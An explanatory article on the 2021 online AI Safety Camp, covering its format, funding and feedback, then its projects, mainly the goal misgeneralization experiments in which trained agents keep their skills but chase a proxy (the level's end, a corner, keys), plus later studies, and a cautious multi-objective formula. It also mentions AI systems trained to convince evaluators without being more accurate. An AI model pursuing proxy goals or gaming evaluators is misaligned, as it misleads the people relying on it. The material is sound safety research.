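# AI Safety Camp 5: the online research camp of 2021

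## How the camp moved online and how the 2021 edition worked

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a programme in which people who want to try AI safety research form small teams, each working on one problem. Volunteers founded it in 2018. AI safety research looks for ways to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, and much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what people actually want. According to the *AI Safety Camp* page on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, the camp is a non-profit for people with diverse skills who want to collaborate on an open problem in reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly severe disaster. The fifth edition, AISC5, ran online from January to May 2021.

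### The residential camps and the Toronto plan

The first three editions were residential and lasted about ten days each. According to AI Safety Camp's statistics, 20 people worked in five teams in Las Palmas, Gran Canaria, in April 2018. That October, 27 people worked in ten teams at Louti, near Prague, and in April and May 2019, 28 people worked in nine teams in Madrid. The Madrid camp cost €750 per participant, compared with €547 at Louti. The organisers recorded an experienced researcher's rough verdict that Madrid was "on the edge of fundable", and they thought it was probably their least well-organised edition.

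AI Safety Camp planned its first North American camp for early May 2020 in Toronto, and invited early-career AI researchers and people hoping to switch from other fields. Attendance was free, and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on risks to humanity's long-term future, covered room and board. After COVID ruled out the venue, the organisers kept the early May timing and moved the camp to video calls, where 24 participants worked in six teams from 1 to 10 May.

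AISC4 therefore ran online too, but it was a ten-day camp that the organisers had planned as residential. Remmelt Ellen, who has organised or advised every edition up to the tenth, later named Madrid and AISC4 as the two lowest in quality. He was burned out during Madrid, and AISC4 had to move online quickly in 2020. AISC5 was the first edition that the organisers planned as an online camp, and they spread it over four months, from 23 January to 30 May 2021.

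### Applicants, topics and teams in 2021

Ellen, Rebecca Baron, Richard Möhn, Max Chiswick and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill organised AISC5. Chiswick had been a participant the year before and also joined one of the 2021 teams. According to AI Safety Camp's statistics, the organisers received 39 applications, interviewed 28 people and accepted 23, of whom 22 took part. They accepted more than half of the applicants, compared with roughly one in five a year later, when 229 people applied and 49 were accepted.

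AI Safety Camp outlined the format in a public summary on 28 June 2021. New collaborators from around the world first discussed possible topics and decided on a concrete research proposal. They then prepared online as a team and did the research in intensive coworking sprints. Zoom rooms replaced the physical venue. Each team presented its findings to the others at a final online weekend, and most teams intended to continue afterwards.

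In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher who interviewed past participants and mentors, put a participant's workload at about a hundred hours. Over the eighteen weeks of AISC5, that comes to five or six hours a week. The figure is only a rough guide to 2021, because Steiner was describing the camp in general.

The participants chose their own topics. In a comment on Steiner's post, Ellen explained that before the sixth edition, the organisers mostly gave teams a list of willing mentors to approach once they had settled on a topic. The organisers matched at most a few teams per camp with a fitting mentor. That agrees with the 2021 summary, in which two of the six teams name a research mentor. Peter Vamplew advised one team, which used his earlier method for handling several goals at once as the benchmark to beat. Michael Cohen advised another,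 which wanted to write a working program from a theoretical design he had co-authored for a pessimistic agent. Two more teams had an outside collaborator who was not called a mentor.

Some topics were older than the camp. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report, Evan Hubinger, a guest manager at the fund, wrote that David Reber had applied for money to build a demonstration of Cohen's agent and planned to do so at AI Safety Camp. Reber was one of the five members of Cohen's team. The organisers did not introduce the post of "research lead" until 2023.

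The organisers count 12 teams in their statistics, twice as many as in 2020, but six in their public summary, and they don't explain the difference in either document. The six teams in the summary have 23 members, including the organiser Chiswick, so they appear to account for all 22 participants. In a separate list of research outputs, AI Safety Camp includes a team on extracting human preferences under both AISC4 and AISC5, with a blog post under the earlier edition and code under the later one. None of that team's five members appears in the summary. Including it would bring the count to seven, still five short of 12.

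### Money

The organisers raised no new funds for AISC5. They had received $40,014 for the Toronto camp but spent only $11,162 because they had no venue to pay for, which left $28,852 for the following year. They budgeted $13,433 for AISC5 and spent $10,191, leaving $18,660.

The camp cost $463 per participant, almost the same as AISC4 ($465), although it lasted more than ten times as long. Most of the expense of a residential camp is beds and meals, which add up by the day and which an online camp doesn't provide. In 2022 running costs fell to $67 per participant.

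### How participants rated it

After each edition, the organisers asked participants for scores. The averages below, out of five, are for AISC5 and the editions just before and after it, all of which were online.

| | AISC4 (2020) | AISC5 (2021) | AISC6 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the camp | 3.83 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| Mentors and feedback | 3.72 | 3.58 | 4.11 |
| Satisfaction with own productivity | 3.33 | 3.32 | 3.53 |
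| Likelihood of asking a teammate for help | 4.33 | 4.00 | 4.21 |
| Likelihood of asking someone outside the team for help | 3.28 | 3.00 | 2.74 |

Participants liked the planned online camp better than the improvised one, but they rated their productivity practically the same over four months of part-time work as over the improvised camp's ten days. Mentoring was weak in 2021 and improved the next year, when mentors began to set the topics.

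Readiness to ask someone from another team for help fell at each step and was 2.50 in both 2023 and 2024. The move online, which ended the shared meals of a residential camp, cannot explain the fall after AISC4, because AISC4 was also online. Growth may have contributed from 2022 on, since the camp went from 22 participants to 45 that year, but the drop between 2020 and 2021 came as participant numbers fell slightly.

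All of this is based on 19 feedback forms per edition. Average satisfaction rose by about a third of a point between 2020 and 2021, a change that six of 19 people could produce by each giving one point more. One of the 2021 forms came from an external collaborator, so 18 of the 22 participants responded. In 2022 only 19 of 45 did, and those who responded may well have been happier than those who didn't.

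The questions also changed. In 2020 the organisers reworded the one about overall satisfaction, which makes the residential camps' scores of 4.46 to 4.76 hard to compare with those of the online camps. In 2021 they left out the question about socialising, in their words "for some reason", although its answers would have been the most interesting ones from the first edition planned as online. On a separate ten-point scale, participants' likelihood of recommending the camp to a friend changed little, from 8.44 to 8.21 and then 8.68.

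### What changed after 2021

From AISC6 on, teams no longer had to come up with a research problem from scratch. In Adam Shimi's call for that edition, *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!* (2021), mentors proposed the problems and supervised the work, and applicants signed up for a problem that interested them. Shimi, one of the organisers, addressed people who did not yet trust their taste in research problems. He set the hours at one per normal workday and seven on each day of a weekend sprint, but this schedule applied only to the 2022 edition.

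Steiner suspected that the organisers made the change because some earlier teams had picked poor projects and run into trouble. Ellen said they had rearranged the format to serve mentors better. Even under the new format, by Steiner's account, half or more of the 2022 teams ended up exploring angles that their mentors had not planned. About three mentors were a little negative about the experience, and three were somewhat to very positive.

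Unlike the online camps before and after it, AISC7 was an in-person retreat for 11 invited participants, held at Louti in October 2022. The camp introduced research leads in 2023. In its call for AISC8, AI Safety Camp defined a research lead as the person behind a proposal, who steers the project and does research alongside the rest of the team. A team coordinator handles meetings and checks on progress, and everyone works at least ten hours a week. The camp grew quickly under this arrangement. In 2025, 156 team members joined 31 teams, about seven times the intake of AISC5.

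AI Safety Camp ran its eleventh edition online again, from January to April 2026. People with an idea and some research experience applied to be project leads, an organiser helped them refine their plans, and the leads then picked their team members from the applicants. In its call for leads, AI Safety Camp asked for at least ten hours a week and welcomed projects aimed at stopping or pausing AI development as well as technical research. It had no money for stipends at that point. Early in 2026, Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* sought $90,000 for the next round, with a minimum of $20,000.

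### What outsiders thought the camp was good for

While AISC5 was running, the Long-Term Future Fund published a new assessment of the camp along with a grant of $85,000. The organisers recorded the grant under AISC6 and meant part of it for the 2022 retreat, so it does not appear in the 2021 accounts. Oliver Habryka, a manager at the fund, wrote the assessment. His view of the camp had changed over several rounds of grants. In 2019 he had heard broadly good things from participants and worried mainly about personal conflicts at long in-person events. In the next round he was less sure, because he had seen little evidence of what the camps achieved and feared that newcomers were getting too little feedback from experienced researchers.

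For the 2021 report, he surveyed a subset of past participants and talked to alumni who had gone on to promising work. The lack of mentoring still bothered him, and he saw little improvement. But some alumni reported very substantial benefits, and none reported substantial harm. Everyone he reached thought the camp had been at worst slightly less valuable than what they would have done instead. He had also come to think that newcomers wanted more events of this kind than existed, and that the camp was therefore not crowding out a better one.

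Habryka described the fund as the camp's most central and reliable funder, so he was partly evaluating his own earlier decisions, though he had been blunt about his doubts before. His respondents came from previous editions, so their answers did not cover AISC5. A few weeks later, however, AISC5 participants gave mentoring a score of 3.58, which supported his view of it.

Steiner published his post on 13 May 2022 after interviewing participants and mentors, none of them from that year's edition. He had assumed that 35% of the camp's value came from signalling (letting people show their ability to future employers and collaborators), 25% from the research itself and 15% from learning. After the interviews, he attributed 35% to testing fit (letting people find out whether alignment research suits them), 30% to signalling and only 15% to the research. The people he spoke to had mostly wanted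 to finish something they could be proud of in the time available, and they often valued what they had learned about themselves. Some discovered that alignment research was not for them, which Steiner counted as a success.

The percentages are one person's impression. Steiner did not say how many interviews he did, and he did not get to speak to the organisers. Ellen replied that the weighting matched his own impressions of the first five editions. He added that the contacts people made had mattered a great deal for some careers and were hard to separate from the other categories. He agreed that the research done during past camps seemed less valuable than testing fit and networking. But he and other past organisers believed that seriously attempting rigorous research together helps participants a lot in contributing to the field later.

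Steiner's interviewees were less enthusiastic about mentors than he had expected. Most mentors did not put in substantial time, and without that the team made its own decisions and the mentor served as "an occasional shoulder angel plus useful proofreader". Mentoring was thin, but participants who got little of it did not seem to miss it badly, which makes Habryka's complaint look less serious. This was perhaps because many had spent a year or more thinking about alignment before they applied. Interviewees also tended to think they would prefer a remote camp to a physical one, though they had not tried both.

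The camp gave no grades. Ellen recalled that in the early days the organisers had considered evaluating participants so they could recommend the best to senior researchers, but decided against it because they feared people would start competing to display their own work. A novelist with a doctorate in symbolic AI, who took part in 2022, said in another reply that he felt he knew much less about alignment than he had thought at the start, and he took this as proof that he had learned a lot.

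Later opinions offer less evidence. In January 2024 the organisers appealed for money under the title *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, and one commenter thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for holding back. The commenter had heard from colleagues that the camp used to be good, but had no particular reason to believe in its current quality. Another, who had attended in 2022, replied that MATS, a better-known training programme for alignment researchers, could not have replaced the camp.

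### The six projects

Steiner argued that a short camp of fixed length suits work that resembles engineering better than conceptual work, which tends to flounder before it makes progress. The 2021 projects resembled engineering, since all six were machine learning experiments. Five used reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward, such as points in a video game. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it picks its next action, and its value estimate is its prediction of the total future reward from a given situation or action. An agent is out of distribution when conditions differ systematically from those of its training, as when a driving agent trained only by day first drives at night. According to AI Safety Camp's summary, "Showing Objective Robustness Failures" is about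 agents that stay skilful out of distribution but pursue the wrong goal. It became the first experimental demonstration of what researchers now call goal misgeneralization. "Multi-Objective Decision-Making" looked for ways to balance several competing goals without badly failing any of them, and "Pessimistic Ask-For-Help Agents for Safe Exploration" trained agents to turn to a mentor when they were unsure of the danger. "Cooperativity & Common Pool Resources" tested whether a public reputation would stop selfish agents from exhausting a shared resource. "Understanding RL agents using generative visualisation" tried to show what happens inside an agent by generating the scenes that most strongly activate particular parts of its network. The sixth project, "Modularity Loss Function", did not use RL and tried to get neural networks to divide into parts that a researcher could study one at a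 time.

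## The project on agents that pursue the wrong goal

One of the 2021 teams set out to show in an experiment that an AI system can fail in unfamiliar conditions without losing its skills, by using them for something its designers never intended. Alignment researchers had discussed this possibility since at least 2016. If it can happen even when designers reward exactly the right thing in training, then a correct reward is not enough to make a system safe.

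Jack Koch, writing as jbkjr, and Lauro Langosco described the first results on LessWrong in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), alongside a preprint. Langosco, Koch and colleagues published the final version as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour. The intended objective is the reward the designers chose, and the behavioural objective is whatever the agent appears to be optimizing.

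An agent can also fail because it is incompetent. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrated this by changing the contrast of the picture a game-playing agent sees, so that its skills no longer work. They considered a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal potentially more dangerous, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a capable one can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad situations.

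A badly chosen reward can also lead to unwanted behaviour, but then the agent scores well on the reward it received. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators, without making the answers more accurate. When a goal misgeneralizes, the agent scores badly on its training reward.

Mesa-optimization occurs when a trained model develops its own optimization process, such as an internal search for good plans. Much of the early discussion concerned cases where that process aims at the wrong thing. But an agent can pursue the wrong goal without any such process, and Langosco and colleagues said that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization.

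### Moving the coin

CoinRun is a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. The game belongs to Procgen, a collection that OpenAI built to test whether agents learn general skills or just memorize levels. In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall.

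The team trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. They then tested the agents in levels where the coin was in a random but reachable place. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In 2021 the team also tried a CoinRun network that other researchers had published, and it behaved the same way, so the effect was not specific to the team's own training.

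Next, they trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels made the agents miss the coin much less often, and higher percentages helped further. Adam Shimi, who helped organise the next camp, commented on the 2021 post that 2% cut the failures to about a third. He also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the percentage rose. He guessed that a few unusual levels teach an agent that running right isn't enough before it has become competent at anything more complicated.

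For comparison, the researchers calculated how often an agent would pick up the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end picked it up more often than this, so the coin seems to have influenced them slightly.

### Mazes, keys and chests

In the first maze experiment, based on an idea of Evan Hubinger's, the agent was a mouse looking for cheese. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. For the 2022 version they also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a corner region of varying size. Agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because the corner was by then an unreliable guide to the cheese.

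In the second maze experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze, so it could not rely on position. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, which let the agent match either the colour or the shape. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time (n=102, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem). In the 2021 version, the agent instead trained on a yellow gem and then preferred a yellow star to a red gem.

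Keys and Chests, which Matthew Barnett had suggested in 2019, is a maze in which the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Each chest uses up one key, and the agent is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited how many chests the agent could open. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

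Langosco and colleagues named two conditions for failures like these. Training must be varied enough to teach general skills, and it must include a proxy that correlates with the reward at first but not later. Both conditions are common, so they thought the outcome depends mostly on which goal is easier to learn. A proxy may be simpler than the real goal, or it may occur more often, as keys do compared with opened chests. The researchers compared this to evolution, which selects for reproductive success but produced humans who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

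### The actor and the critic

All these agents used an actor-critic method. One part of the network, the actor, is the policy. Another part, the critic, estimates value, and the actor learns from those estimates during training. The critic does not choose actions, so the two can end up with different goals.

To find out what the CoinRun critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The value was much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They then made the end wall permeable. The agent walked through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got there, even though the critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. An actor with the same goal as the critic would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The actor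 had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall. An agent could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one.

The 2021 post also included a less conclusive analysis using visualisation tools that Jacob Hilton and others had developed for CoinRun agents. The network seemed to attach value to the coin in ordinary levels, but generally not when the coin was moved. Hilton agreed in a comment that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level, but he had reservations about the analysis. The network had trained on the original CoinRun and was tested on the slightly different Procgen version, so the test environment was less familiar to it than the team realised. The team had also used the altered levels both to select internal features and to measure their importance, so a coin feature might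 have affected the value estimate but been too weak to be selected. Even a real drop in the feature's effect could mean either that the network no longer detected the coin properly or that it detected the coin but gave it less weight.

The value comparison and the permeable wall do not depend on selecting features, so they avoid these problems. The 2022 paper relies on these two methods and includes some simpler attribution maps in an appendix.

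### Was the goal really wrong?

One could reasonably object that going to the coin and going to the wall earned the same reward in training, so an agent that learned to run right had learned something consistent with everything it had seen. On this view, the agent made no mistake, and the designers failed to specify which of the two goals they meant.

Langosco and colleagues agreed that CoinRun and the mazes are underspecified, and said that misgeneralization is unavoidable there unless the agent happens to favour the intended goal. But the reward function was correct, since it would have rewarded the agent for reaching the coin anywhere, and it still did not determine what the agent would do. They also expected most complex tasks to contain many proxies.

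The objection is strongest for the yellow line. Neither the yellow gem nor the red line is the right choice until someone decides whether colour or shape matters, and the researchers called choosing the gem misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines. The objection is much weaker when the cheese moved around within a corner region, because the cheese could then be distinguished from the corner during training and the agents still relied on the corner.

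### The formal definition

In 2021 the team had no formal definition of a goal. They relied on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of explaining a system's behaviour as if it had aims. For the 2022 version, David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who joined after the preprint, proposed using a method that Laurent Orseau and others had published in 2018.

The method compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions in one episode. Either an agent pursuing some reward function R produced it, or a device did, meaning a fixed rule d for reacting to what it observes. The probability of the trajectory under each explanation is an average over all the candidates:

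P_agent(τ) = Σ_R P(τ | R) · η(R)

P_device(τ) = Σ_d P(τ | d) · η(d)

Here η(R) is the weight given to each candidate goal R before any behaviour is observed. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and P_agent(τ) is greater than P_device(τ) on average. Bayes' rule then gives each R an updated weight proportional to P(τ | R) · η(R), and the goals with the highest updated weights best explain the behaviour.

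Orseau tested this on artificial trajectories in a 20-by-20 grid. For goal misgeneralization, the trajectories took the shortest path to the place where the goal used to be. The negative logarithm of the trajectory's probability was 14.1 assuming an agent and 30 assuming a device, so the trajectory is e^(30 − 14.1), or about eight million, times more probable under the agent explanation. If both explanations start out equally likely, the probability of an agent is 1 / (1 + e^−15.9), or 0.9999999, which the table gives as 0.9999.

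The printed figures are rounded, which matters more for the capability failure, where the trajectories wandered randomly unless they hit a memorized path. Its printed values of 72 and 69 would give a probability of 0.047, but the table lists 0.0674. A difference of 2.6 before rounding, rather than 3, would explain the discrepancy.

The method classified all four kinds of trajectory as expected, but a program had generated the trajectories to fit the categories. Langosco and colleagues did not apply the definition to their CoinRun agents. They acknowledged that it is hard to choose sensible weights for all possible goals, and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

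### From camp project to conference paper

The camp's public summary, *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, lists Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau as team members and Langosco as an external collaborator. Lee Sharkey was on the visualisation team, which also used CoinRun. Koch and Langosco had independently proposed demonstrating the failure. Sharkey suggested Procgen, came up with the CoinRun demonstration and led the actor-critic experiments. Langosco and Pfau modified the games.

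Krueger also proposed the experiment with the growing corner region and did much of the writing. Orseau joined after the deadline for adding authors, so he is listed on the later online version but not in the official record of ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Le shared the credit in 2021 but is not an author of the 2022 paper. In the acknowledgements, the team thanks the camp's organisers for bringing them together, and Hubinger and Rohin Shah for guidance. The camp and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, funded the work.

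Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey presented *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* at ICML in 2021, using the team's original term, "objective robustness failure". Shah then proposed "goal misgeneralization", and the team adopted it to avoid confusion with badly specified rewards and having two terms for one thing. Langosco di Langosco and colleagues gave a spotlight talk at ICML 2022 using the new name. Shah's group also ran CoinRun agents, and its website, *Goal Misgeneralization*, shows videos that the group describes as cherry-picked.

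Shah wrote in 2021 that he was glad someone had finally run these experiments, and he particularly liked CoinRun because the agent so clearly kept its skills. Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, covered the experiments in "We Were Right! Real Inner Misalignment". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin as its example of goal misgeneralization. Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions than Langosco and colleagues, who only inferred goals from behaviour and noted that other goals might explain it too. *Institutional AI* (2026), for example, calls goal misgeneralization studies the most direct evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence".

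### Later studies of the maze agents

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of the original maze agents, which had been trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five region in the corner. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three distances in the maze. The agent was more attracted to cheese that was closer in a straight line, even when the path to it was the same length. They concluded that the agent had several goals and that which one it pursued depended on the situation.

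They also found eleven channels inside the network that tracked the position of the cheese. By changing just one of 32,768 activations (the numbers the network computes at that stage), they could often send the agent to a place they chose. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. This agent, at least, had not simply learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese.

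The preference for colour has turned out to be fragile. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. The agents detected the object through one colour channel of the image, and the choice of channel was arbitrary. Repeating the training with a different random seed could change the preference. Langosco and colleagues had reported consistent results across several seeds, but that is a small sample compared with more than 1,000 agents.

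In other mazes, shape matters more. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes. Most agents trained on one object and then on a second. Each agent was then tested on 276 pairs of objects. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. When the two training objects shared a feature, agents learned less about what was new in the second one. Brown and Young used these patterns to build a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history.

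### Preventing it

The CoinRun results suggest that it would help to include some training levels where the goal and the proxy differ. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, including Krueger, 2025) examines what happens when such levels are rare. Ordinary training tries to maximize the average reward but never fully succeeds. Suppose it stops within ε of the best possible average, on a scale where each level is worth at most 1. An agent that pursues the proxy loses reward only in the levels where the goal and the proxy differ, and at most 1 in each. If those levels make up a share α of the total, the agent loses at most α on average. Whenever α is no greater than ε, training can therefore stop with an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

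Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the reward an agent gets in a level and the reward the best possible agent would get there. An adversary keeps choosing the levels with the highest regret. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so it will see more and more of those levels. The researchers proved that an agent within ε of the optimum under this scheme stays within ε of the best possible reward for any later mix of the same levels.

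In two of three small grid games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were revealing, so the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is not enough in every game. In the third grid game, 1% was enough. The best version of the adversary prevented the failure in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing, but it had to be given the highest possible score for every level. With estimated scores, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The method also requires a reward that is correct in the unusual levels and a way to produce those levels.

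### Language models

The 2021 preprint warned that its experiments did not prove that the problem would occur in systems people care about. Evidence from language models suggests that it might, but this evidence is less clear because a language model's training goal can't be stated as simply as "get the coin".

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closest to the original experiments. A language model agent moved through a grid and always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door. When the key was useless, it still influenced the agent's behaviour. The researchers suspected that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in its instructions. The result resembles Keys and Chests, but the agent's attraction to keys probably came from text about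 games, not from a reward for collecting them.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralization with emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow subject makes a language model misbehave much more broadly. The connection is loose, because some of the training sets that cause emergent misalignment consist of harmful advice, whereas the reward in CoinRun was correct.

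Remedies for language models are also less certain. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that eliciting an unwanted trait during training can suppress it later. Another approach is to grade each step of a model's reasoning as well as the final answer. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for step-by-step grading comes mainly from mathematics, where each step can be checked, and does not show that this approach would catch an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

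## Two projects on making agents cautious

Two of the 2021 teams worked on how an agent chooses between actions. Robert Klassert, Roland Pihlakas and Ben Smith wanted to keep an agent with several goals from sacrificing one for the others. Jamie Bernardi, David Reber, Magdalena Wache, Peter Barnett and Max Clarke wanted an agent that is still learning about its surroundings to ask for help before doing something dangerous.

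### Several goals at once

The simplest way to give an agent several goals is to score each action on every goal and add up the scores. But a large enough gain on one goal can outweigh any loss on another. A delivery robot could break everything it carries and still score well overall if it were fast enough.

Peter Vamplew, the team's mentor, had already published a different rule with colleagues. Their agent has a primary objective, which is its task, and an alignment objective, which penalises unwanted effects on its surroundings. It first tries to bring the alignment objective up to a threshold, and only then looks for the best result on the task, so no gain on the task can make up for violating the threshold. Such a rule is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. But someone has to choose the threshold,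 and while the agent is still experimenting, every way of finishing the task may look too risky, so it doesn't finish.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, looked for a compromise. A maximin rule picks the action whose worst score is highest. A soft maximin rule gives the worst scores extra weight but still counts the others. The most successful of the team's four formulas was "split-function exp-log loss aversion", or SFELLA. It converts the score x on each objective as follows, and then adds up the results:

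f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) if x ≤ 0

The logarithm makes each further gain count for less, and the exponential makes each further loss count for more. In the experiments, x was the agent's estimate of an action's value for one objective.

Suppose an agent can be fast or careful:

| Action | Task | Side effects | Plain sum | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −3 | 7 | 2.40 − 19.09 = −16.69 |
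| Careful | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.61 + 0 = 1.61 |

The fast action has the higher plain sum, but it would need a task score of almost a billion to outscore the careful action under SFELLA.

However, SFELLA's result depends on the units. If all four scores are divided by ten, the plain sum is still higher for the fast action, at 0.7 to 0.4. But the fast action now scores higher under SFELLA too, at 0.343 to 0.336, because both halves of the formula are nearly straight lines close to zero, which makes SFELLA behave much like a plain sum.

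### Bottles, doors and a box

The team tested the formulas in four small grid games from Vamplew's earlier work, using code he provided. In BreakableBottles, the agent has to deliver two bottles along a corridor of five squares. It earns 25 points per delivery and loses one point per step. It can carry both bottles at once, but then it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each square, and a dropped bottle breaks. The researchers judged the agents by a separate score, hidden from them, which subtracts 50 points for each bottle left on the floor.

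UnbreakableBottles is the same game, except that the agent can pick up dropped bottles. In Doors, the agent can take a shortcut but should close the doors behind it. In Sokoban, the agent has to move a box out of its way without pushing the box into a corner, where it would be stuck.

At the end of the camp, the team reported that SFELLA did better than the thresholded rule in BreakableBottles across a range of penalties. The paper followed in July 2021, at a workshop whose proceedings Vamplew co-edited. Smith and colleagues ran each game with its original rewards and in eight variants, multiplying or dividing either the task reward or the alignment penalty by 10 or 100. In the original BreakableBottles, SFELLA scored 5.57 and the thresholded rule 2.55. SFELLA scored higher in seven of the game's nine versions, and scored lower when the alignment penalty was 100 times smaller or larger.

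These scores are averages over 5,000 episodes of training, so they mostly reflect how many mistakes an agent makes while it learns. After training, the best new formula and the thresholded rule scored almost the same. Faster learning is still useful if an agent has to learn in the real world, where its mistakes do damage.

For a journal article published in 2023, the team repeated every condition 100 times. The average scores during training, with the original rewards, were:

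| Game | Plain sum | Thresholded rule | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 1.48 | 1.81 | 6.54 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 28.76 | 27.09 | 27.99 |
| Doors | −0.47 | 3.87 | 4.38 |
| Sokoban | −14.97 | 10.76 | −10.29 |

SFELLA's lead in BreakableBottles held up. Some agents with the thresholded rule stalled at around episode 2,000 and only caught up at around episode 4,000. After training, agents with either rule scored 36, the score for carrying one bottle at a time without wasting a step. The team suspected that SFELLA learned faster because it responds to every small change in a score, while a threshold does not. To test this, they rounded the scores more and more coarsely before applying the formula. Rounding to the nearest 100 eliminated SFELLA's lead.

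In Sokoban, SFELLA did much worse than the thresholded rule, averaging 4.36 after training compared with 40. The plain sum averaged −4. SFELLA's average over 100 runs is exactly what 19 runs at 40 and 81 runs at −4 would produce. A score of −4 fits an agent that reaches the goal quickly and leaves the box stuck in the corner, so about four in five SFELLA agents seem to have done the kind of irreversible damage the formula was supposed to prevent. In the workshop paper, SFELLA had scored 11.06 in the same game, slightly more than the thresholded rule, so the problem only became visible in the larger experiment.

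When the team made the alignment penalty ten times larger, SFELLA also reached 40 in Sokoban. The original penalty was probably too small for the steep part of the curve to matter, as in the example with the scores divided by ten. The team had predicted that SFELLA would work better than a threshold when the size of the rewards changed, and they acknowledged that the results went against this prediction.

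### Food, drink and gold

The journal article also describes a foraging test, in which an agent must keep itself supplied with food and drink. Each source provides one and uses up the other, and the square between them uses up a little of both. An agent using the plain sum settled on a single resource to avoid the losses from moving. An agent using SFELLA balanced the two, but so did one using −e^(−x), an older formula by M. Rolf that gives very little weight to gains. Their results hardly differed, and SFELLA's advantage in food was about four extra steps of eating in 5,000.

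The team then added gold, but collecting it left the agent with somewhat less food and drink. When gold was worth as much as food, the agent using SFELLA collected no more of it than the agent using Rolf's formula. When gold was worth 16 times as much, the SFELLA agent spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps on it, compared with 40 for the other agent, and ended up with slightly less food and drink. Rolf's formula has an upper limit, so beyond a certain point more gold makes almost no difference to the agent. SFELLA has no such limit, so its agent can still respond to a large opportunity.

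All these games have two or three objectives, and the designers could measure each one exactly. To use SFELLA for human values, someone would have to list the values, decide where zero lies on each and put them on suitable scales. A badly chosen scale alone can remove the caution, as happened in Sokoban. The hidden score also depends on a choice of weighting, which Smith and colleagues called arbitrary. One unit of alignment is worth between 10 and 50 units of performance, depending on the game.

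The team hoped that SFELLA would eventually handle many more objectives. But if an agent has dozens of goals, almost anything it does will be bad for one of them, and doing nothing may always look best. Smith and colleagues called this decision paralysis. They proposed that the agent ask a human whenever the cautious formula rejects an action that a plain sum would have chosen and no other plan is usable. They did not test the idea, but they pointed to the design by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter that the other team was trying to build.

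### An agent that assumes the worst

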